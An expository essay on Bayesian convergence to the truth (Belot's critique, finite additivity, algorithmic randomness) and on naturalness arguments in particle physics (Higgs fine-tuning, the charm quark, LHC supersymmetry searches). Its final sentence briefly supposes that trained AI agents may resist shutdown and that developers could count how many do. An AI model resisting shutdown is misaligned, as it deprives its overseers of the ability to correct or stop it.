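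*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1997) uses probability instead of category on a space of priors. Two agents with randomly drawn priors see the same infinite sequence of zeros and ones. With probability 1, the agents have no chance of coming to agree about the next digit. Their priors are also mutually singular, so each is certain of a set of sequences that the other considers impossible.

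Suppose two agents are each certain of a coin's bias, and the two biases are drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. The biases almost surely differ, and no evidence brings the agents together. But if each agent starts with a positive density over the possible biases, both expect to agree eventually. A population of such agents doesn't satisfy Miller and Sanchirico's definition of a random draw, which they describe as very unrestrictive. Their theorem therefore predicts disagreement only among people whose priors come from the kind of distribution it assumes. Miller and Sanchirico likewise ask economists to justify restrictions on beliefs with evidence about human behavior.

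### Does topology carry any weight?

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's standard is self-defeating. They attribute two conditions to him. The weaker forbids giving probability 1 to a meager set of sequences, and the stronger requires giving every meager set probability 0. Under the stronger condition, an agent must be certain, whatever the evidence, that the share of heads keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, because this behavior is topologically generic. Even the weaker condition rules out treating a coin as fair.

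A stronger criticism is that no countably additive prior satisfies either condition, because each one gives some comeager set probability zero. If Belot had proposed these conditions as requirements, ordinary Bayesians could not have met them.

But Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, deny that he endorses these conditions. On a more modest reading, his complaint is that rationality should *permit* an agent to doubt that the posterior will converge, while countable additivity forbids this doubt. Showing that nobody should be certain the posterior will oscillate wildly doesn't answer that complaint.

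Huttegger (2015) objects to the infinite setting, arguing in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that we should understand convergence in terms of arbitrarily large but finite numbers of observations. The agent watching the machine gives probability zero to never settling on the truth, but allows for error after finitely many tosses. Before the first toss, the agent gives probability 1.8% to being on the wrong side of $\tfrac12$ about $H$ after ten tosses, and 0.06% after twenty.

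This answers any practical worry about a particular date, but it doesn't fully answer Belot, because $H$ concerns the whole infinite sequence. Belot keeps the infinite setting in his later paper, *Objectivity and Bias*, as the simplest model of inquiry in which the data never run out. He repeats that Bayesians rule out humility where failure is typical.

Zaffora Blando shows that whether convergence is topologically generic depends on the question. Take the hypothesis that at least one heads appears. Every sequence except all tails settles this after finitely many tosses, so a prior that gives every finite string positive probability can fail to converge to the truth on at most one sequence. More generally, such a prior can fail only on the boundary of a hypothesis, which is nowhere dense if the hypothesis is an open set. But every sequence lies on the boundary of the hypothesis that the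 machine eventually produces only tails. Zaffora Blando proves that convergence is topologically generic for several classes of questions close to continuous ones, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it isn't.

### Which sequences lead to the truth

In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024) show that agents with computable priors succeed on exactly the *algorithmically random* sequences. Roughly, these are the sequences that pass every statistical test from a class that a computer can specify, where the prior gives probability 1 to passing each test. The exact class of tests depends on the class of questions.

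A sequence from the machine passes one test if the display eventually shows only tails, or if runs of tails longer than the whole preceding record occur only finitely often. The sequences that mislead the agent fail this test. This clearly describes success and failure, but randomness here is relative to the agent's own prior. Someone who doubts that the prior fits the world has the same reason to doubt that the sequence will be random in this sense.

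### Giving up countable additivity

Adam Elga, followed by Nielsen and Stewart, makes room for humility by requiring only that the probabilities of finitely many disjoint events add up. Suppose the agent still gives $H$ probability $\tfrac12$, but now thinks that if the machine breaks, each particular toss has probability zero of being the last good one. This is consistent with finite additivity but not with countable additivity. The agent then gives every string of $n$ tosses probability $2^{-n}$ whether or not the machine breaks, so its credence in $H$ stays at $\tfrac12$ whatever the data, and it knows in advance that it will never converge.

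Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, show that the proposals also allow credences that converge to certainty in a falsehood. Suppose that a machine that works forever uses a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time, while one that will break uses a fair coin until it breaks. If $H$ is true, the display eventually shows only tails, and each further tails multiplies the odds against $H$ by $\tfrac43$. The credence in $H$ therefore tends to zero on every sequence that makes $H$ true, and it does so with probability 1 if $H$ is false. The agent starts with a credence of $\tfrac12$ in $H$ even though it can foresee all this.

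Nielsen and Stewart can reply that permitting humility doesn't mean recommending every prior that finite additivity allows. But then they need another reason to reject deceptive priors.

Dropping countable additivity doesn't always destroy convergence. Michael Nielsen proposed in 2021 that two conditions are together equivalent to a strong form of it, *almost-uniform* convergence, in which for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the credence converges at a uniform rate outside some event of probability below $\varepsilon$. The conditions correspond to the first two steps in the proof of Lévy's theorem. First, every hypothesis must be close to an event that finitely many observations can decide. Second, probabilities must add up over the possible first times at which a credence crosses a threshold. The undecided agent above violates the first condition, because any event that finitely many tosses decide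 differs from $H$ with probability $\tfrac12$.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, prove that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for almost uniform convergence. The third step can fail because, even if for each level of accuracy there is a small event outside which the agent achieves it, the union of these events can be large without countable additivity. They construct a prior that meets both conditions and converges with probability 1, but not almost uniformly. They also construct priors that converge almost uniformly without being countably additive. It remains open whether Nielsen's conditions always guarantee convergence with probability 1.

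Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni approach the question using axioms for subjective probability. They distinguish doubt that data can show whether a universal law exists from doubt that data can identify the law, and relate both kinds of doubt to countable additivity.

Brian Weatherson instead represents an agent's opinion with several priors. Suppose one prior gives probability 1 to the machine never breaking and another gives probability 1 to it breaking. The second then gives probability 1 to the first failing on $H$. So the agent is not certain that all of these priors will reach the truth, even though each prior gives probability 1 to its own success. Whether this counts as humility depends on whether it is enough to doubt one's priors individually.

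### When failure is a reason for doubt

Category is a poor guide to how much an agent should doubt. If the agent is certain that the machine tosses a fair coin forever, the failure set for $H$ contains only the countably many sequences that are all tails from some point on, so it is meager. If the agent gives a breakdown even a one-in-a-million chance, spread over the possible times as before, the failure set becomes comeager. Yet only the second agent can discover a breakdown, so it would be strange if admitting the possibility gave it more reason to worry.

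Belot could reply that the problem is hard for both agents, since every method fails on some sequences. That is true, but it doesn't depend on category or determine how likely either agent is to meet one of those sequences. The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that, for the agent, this likelihood is a matter of credence. An agent who gives the failure set probability zero already believes that the actual sequence lies outside it.

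A good reason for doubt would concern what produces the sequence. Suppose an opponent knows the agent's prior and controls the display. The opponent can show tails until the agent is 99% sure that the machine has broken, then show heads once, and repeat this forever. The agent's prior gives this sequence probability zero, but anyone who knows about the opponent expects it. Because the failure set is comeager, such an opponent can always succeed, as in the Banach–Mazur game, but this is not evidence that one exists.

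An agent who suspects this opponent can give the deceptive sequence positive probability, and will then recognize it if it appears. But the revised prior has its own failure set, which also has probability zero. Belot is therefore right that countably additive Bayesians can respond to any particular suspicion but can't express a general doubt that they will reach the truth about $H$. Whether they should have that doubt depends on what they know about the source of the sequence, and they can't learn about the source from the fact that the failure set is comeager.

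## Naturalness in particle physics as a test of prediction

Nobody knows what selected the constants of nature, or whether anything did. Many physicists have nonetheless predicted new particles by assuming *naturalness*, which roughly means that a theory should match our observations without an extremely precise choice of constants. Physicists can search for the predicted particles with accelerators, so naturalness has a record of successes and failures.

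### The Higgs mass

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Its mass is 125 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, explains why a mass this small is puzzling. According to quantum theory, interactions with short-lived "virtual" particles change the mass, so that

$$m_H^2 = m_0^2 + \delta, \qquad |\delta| \approx 0.03\,\Lambda^2.$$

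Here $\delta$ is the contribution of the virtual particles, and $\Lambda$ is the highest energy at which the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds. Physicists choose the constant $m_0^2$ to fit the observed mass.

If $\Lambda$ is 1 TeV (1,000 GeV), $\delta$ is about 30,000 GeV², roughly twice the observed squared mass of 15,625 GeV². If $\Lambda$ is 10 TeV, $\delta$ is about 3 million GeV², and $m_0^2$ has to cancel 99.5% of it. If the Standard Model is valid up to the Planck energy of about $10^{19}$ GeV, where gravity becomes strong, $m_0^2$ and $\delta$ must cancel to about one part in $10^{32}$. Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimeter wide.

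New particles with masses near 1 TeV could remove the need for such a cancellation. In supersymmetry, the most popular proposal, every known particle has a partner, and the pair's contributions to the Higgs mass largely cancel.

Some physicists deny that there is a problem. *The Higgs boson, naturalness, and the Universe* (2026) calls the fine-tuning unphysical because no experiment can measure $m_0^2$ and $\delta$ separately. Williams answers this kind of objection in *Naturalness, the Autonomy of Scales, and the 125 GeV Higgs*. Physicists can remove $\Lambda$ from the calculation, but any heavy particle that interacts with the Higgs boson still contributes in proportion to the square of its mass. How serious the problem is may therefore depend on whether such particles exist. Giudice notes that the physicist Mikhail Shaposhnikov accepts the problem for theories with very heavy particles,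 but argues that it may disappear if there is no new mass scale below the Planck energy.

### Two criteria

In 1979 Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a constant may be very small only if replacing it with zero "would increase the symmetry of the system". The electron's mass passes this test. A theory with massless electrons has an extra symmetry, so every correction to the electron's mass is proportional to the mass itself, and a small mass stays small. The Standard Model has no symmetry that protects the Higgs mass in this way.

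't Hooft's criterion doesn't refer to volume or probability. Theories with a massless electron form a null, nowhere dense set, and the real theory is extremely close to that set because the electron's mass is tiny relative to the Planck energy. The criterion permits such a small mass because the theory would gain a symmetry if the mass were zero, and that symmetry explains why the mass is small.

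In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice measured naturalness with a number:

$$\Delta = \max_i\left|\frac{a_i}{M_Z^2}\,\frac{\partial M_Z^2}{\partial a_i}\right|.$$

The $a_i$ are the constants of the theory, and $M_Z$ is the mass of the Z boson, which a theory of the Higgs boson should also explain. $\Delta$ is roughly the percentage change in $M_Z^2$ when the most influential constant changes by 1%.

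Suppose a theory implies $M_Z^2 = a - b$. The observed mass is 91 GeV, so the difference must be 8,281 GeV². If $a = 828{,}100$ and $b = 819{,}819$, raising $a$ by 1% doubles $M_Z^2$, so $\Delta = 100$. Physicists call this a tuning of 1%. According to *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019), Barbieri and Giudice allowed cancellations of at most one order of magnitude, or $\Delta = 10$, and derived upper limits on the masses of supersymmetric particles.

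### A small region, but not a negligible one

In the plane of pairs $(a, b)$, the two constants cancel exactly on the line $a = b$, which is null and nowhere dense. The actual constants are not on that line, because the Z boson has a mass. The pairs for which $a - b$ lies between 0 and 8,281 form an open strip beside it. An open strip is not null, meager or shy, however narrow it is, so calling it small requires a measure that gives it a size.

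The usual way of converting $\Delta$ to a percentage also assumes a measure. If $b$ is fixed at 819,819 and $a$ is uniform between 0 and 828,100, then $a$ exceeds $b$ with probability 1%, which is $1/\Delta$. Other distributions give different probabilities. If the squared Higgs mass is uniform between zero and the square of the Planck energy, the probability that it is as small as the observed value is about $10^{-34}$. If instead its logarithm is uniform, with the squared mass ranging from 1 GeV² to the same upper limit, the probability is 11%.

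$\Delta$ can also be large when nothing improbable has happened. Williams mentions the energy scale of the strong nuclear force, about 0.3 GeV, which physicists regard as a prime example of naturalness even though no symmetry explains why it is so far below the Planck energy $M$. The scale is roughly $M e^{-c/g^2}$, where $g$ is the strength of the force at the Planck energy and $c$ is a fixed number. The exponent is about $-45$, which makes the scale so sensitive to $g$ that raising $g$ by 1% more than doubles it. Yet the scale is tiny for a wide range of values of $g$. If $g$ were 10% larger, the scale would still be only about $10^{-16}$ of $M$.

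### From the charm quark to the LHC

The best-known success of naturalness came in 1974. The neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, comes in two kinds whose masses differ by only 7 parts in $10^{15}$. In a theory with the three quarks then known, the predicted difference grows with $\Lambda^2$. Giudice shows that this prediction exceeds the measured value unless new physics appears below about 2 GeV. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this argument to estimate the mass of the charm quark, which experimenters then found at about 1.2 GeV.

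Gaillard and Lee relied on more than naturalness to predict the charm quark's mass. As *Kaon and Charm Physics* explains, theorists had already proposed the quark for other reasons, so Gaillard and Lee knew how it would affect kaons and had to estimate only its mass. Naturalness still mattered, because the upper limit on the mass would have been ten times as high if they had allowed a cancellation to 1%.

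Giudice gives two more examples, the positron and the rho meson, which both appear at about the energy where naturalness implies there should be something new. But physicists made these arguments only after discovering the particles, so Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, counts only charm as a prediction.

The clearest failure is the cosmological constant, which acts like an energy of empty space and makes the universe expand faster. Virtual particles contribute to it. For their contribution to be as small as the observed value, known physics would have to break down at about 0.003 eV. A photon of visible light has several hundred times that energy, and known physics works at that energy and at far higher ones. Hossenfelder also counts it as a failure that the strong nuclear force preserves a symmetry it could violate, for no known reason. That case is less clear, because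 an undiscovered particle called the axion could still explain it.

Giudice recalls that requiring tuning no worse than 10% led to the prediction that LEP2, an accelerator that preceded the LHC, would find supersymmetric particles. It found none. In 2008, before the LHC had produced results, he estimated that naturalness required new physics below about 1 TeV.

The LHC has found no such particles so far. The partners of the top quark and the gluon, called top squarks and gluinos, matter most for the Higgs mass. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reports that ATLAS has excluded top squarks with masses up to 1.23 TeV if they decay into a top quark and a massless invisible particle. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026), a newer search that includes data from 2022 and 2023, excludes them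 up to 1.06 TeV using only collisions that produce two charged leptons. For gluinos that decay into top quarks, *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) gives an ATLAS limit of 2.44 TeV.

The limits depend on the other particles in the model. If the top squark is only slightly heavier than the particles it decays into, the visible products have little energy and are easy to miss. In such cases, the CMS experiment's *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (2026) excludes top squarks only up to about 500–540 GeV.

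CMS physicists sampled about 500,000 models from a version of supersymmetry with 19 free parameters and calculated how many the searches together exclude. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (Sekmen, 2025) describes a group of models that are not excluded and also pass further tests, including one for fine-tuning. The share of models not excluded depends on how the physicists chose the sample, which contains only supersymmetric models, so it isn't the probability that supersymmetry is true.

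Physicists have also relaxed the standard for naturalness. According to a review Williams cites, they first accepted values of $\Delta$ around 10, then 100, and now often 1,000. A higher threshold may be reasonable, since coincidences at the 1% level do happen. But if physicists raise the threshold whenever a search finds nothing, naturalness no longer makes a prediction that an experiment can refute.

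### Does naturalness need a probability?

Hossenfelder argues that calling a set of constants unlikely requires a probability distribution, and nobody has one for the laws of nature. Physicists often assume a distribution with a width of about 1 and conclude that constants should be about 1. If they assumed a width of $10^{-14}$, they would expect differences of about $10^{-14}$. Calling the narrower distribution finely tuned would require a probability distribution over distributions, and so on. We observe only one set of constants, so we can't use frequencies to choose among these distributions.

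Her historical example is an argument that the Earth does not move. Ancient Greek astronomers placed Saturn about 20,000 Earth radii away and assumed the stars were not much further. If the Earth circled the Sun, stars that close would visibly shift during the year, but nobody saw a shift. The stars are vastly further away, which is unsurprising given how stars and galaxies form. The astronomers had guessed the distribution of distances without knowing the process behind it.

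*The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) agrees that naturalness is useful only if the constants come from a distribution, but accepts that premise. *Assumptions for Naturalness* (2019), a physicist's blog post, tries to justify the expectation instead. It assumes that the ultimate theory has no adjustable constants, and argues that physicists know enough such theories to tell what constants they produce at low energies. This is better than assuming an even spread over all numbers, because it concerns what might generate the constants. But it works only if the theories physicists have studied resemble the true one.

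Other physicists defend naturalness with Bayesian inference. As Hossenfelder describes these arguments, symmetry links the constants of a natural theory, so the theory allows fewer outcomes and gains more support when one of them occurs. For example, if the observed Higgs mass were 100 times as probable under a supersymmetric model as under the Standard Model, observing it would multiply the odds in favor of supersymmetry by 100. If the supersymmetric model also gave a 95% chance that the LHC would have found a partner particle by now, the failure to find one would divide the odds by 20, leaving a factor of 5.

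This approach has the advantage of taking both the Higgs mass and the failed searches into account. Hossenfelder objects that the factor of 100 depends on distributions for the constants, and that such comparisons often ignore the penalty for assuming an extra symmetry. A Bayesian can include that penalty in the initial odds and treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, which don't require many universes. But physicists with different initial beliefs may reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

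Williams defines naturalness as the absence of sensitive links between physics at very different scales, a definition that doesn't involve probability. We can predict the path of a billiard ball without knowing much about its atoms, and particle theories usually have the same feature. The mass of a particle like the Higgs boson is an exception. In one of Williams's calculations, changing the twentieth decimal place of a constant at $10^{19}$ GeV changes its value at $10^5$ GeV by about $10^8$. In *Two Notions of Naturalness*, he argues that the general structure of such theories justifies expecting scales to be independent.

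This sensitivity is a fact about the equations, so stating it requires no measure. Predicting a new particle from it takes a further step, because a sensitive theory can still be true. Williams takes that step because scales have been independent in the past, which is ordinary empirical evidence and can be outweighed. Hossenfelder accepts the sensitivity but denies that it counts against a theory, since nobody can vary the constants of nature. Bain (2019), in *Why be Natural?*, rejects both the argument that unnatural theories are improbable and Williams's argument from independent scales. The only reason he finds compelling for valuing naturalness is that it supports an account of how large-scale phenomena emerge.

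Physicists assume that microscopic details are not finely arranged, both in particle physics and when they derive the behavior of gases from that of molecules. Wallace (2019) argues in *Naturalness and Emergence* that if this assumption simply fails for the Higgs boson, physicists have no reliable reason to make it elsewhere. But they have tested its consequences for gases in many experiments, and those results would still hold if the Higgs mass turned out to be finely tuned.

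### After the failed searches

In *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*, Giudice (2017) estimated that the limits at the time already implied a tuning of about 1% or worse in the simplest supersymmetric models. He considers this a crisis in the sense of a turning point, but argues that failing to find the right explanation doesn't remove the problem. He discusses the possibility that the constants differ between many universes and that observers can exist only in some of them. This would supply a selection process, but physicists don't agree on how to assign probabilities to the universes.

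Others keep part of the original argument. *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026) accepts that the gap between the Higgs mass and the masses of any new particles may be an accident, but still uses supersymmetry or a composite Higgs boson to explain the much larger gap up to the Planck energy. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for Europe's particle physics strategy, presents naturalness as a reason to build new colliders, citing the charm quark. By contrast, *The Higgs Mass and a Perspective on Broken Autonomy of Scales* (2024) accepts that the scales are linked and suggests that the Higgs boson is fundamental in a way that other particles are not.

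There are too few cases to calculate a success rate for naturalness, and they are not independent. The arguments about the Higgs mass and the cosmological constant both extrapolate known theories to very high energies, so they may fail for the same reason. Heavier particles could still explain most of the Higgs puzzle. Even so, the record gives reason not to trust a distribution over constants or goals just because it spreads probability evenly over a wide range. But developers can train many agents and count how many resist shutdown, while physicists can't draw a second set of constants to test the distribution they assumed.
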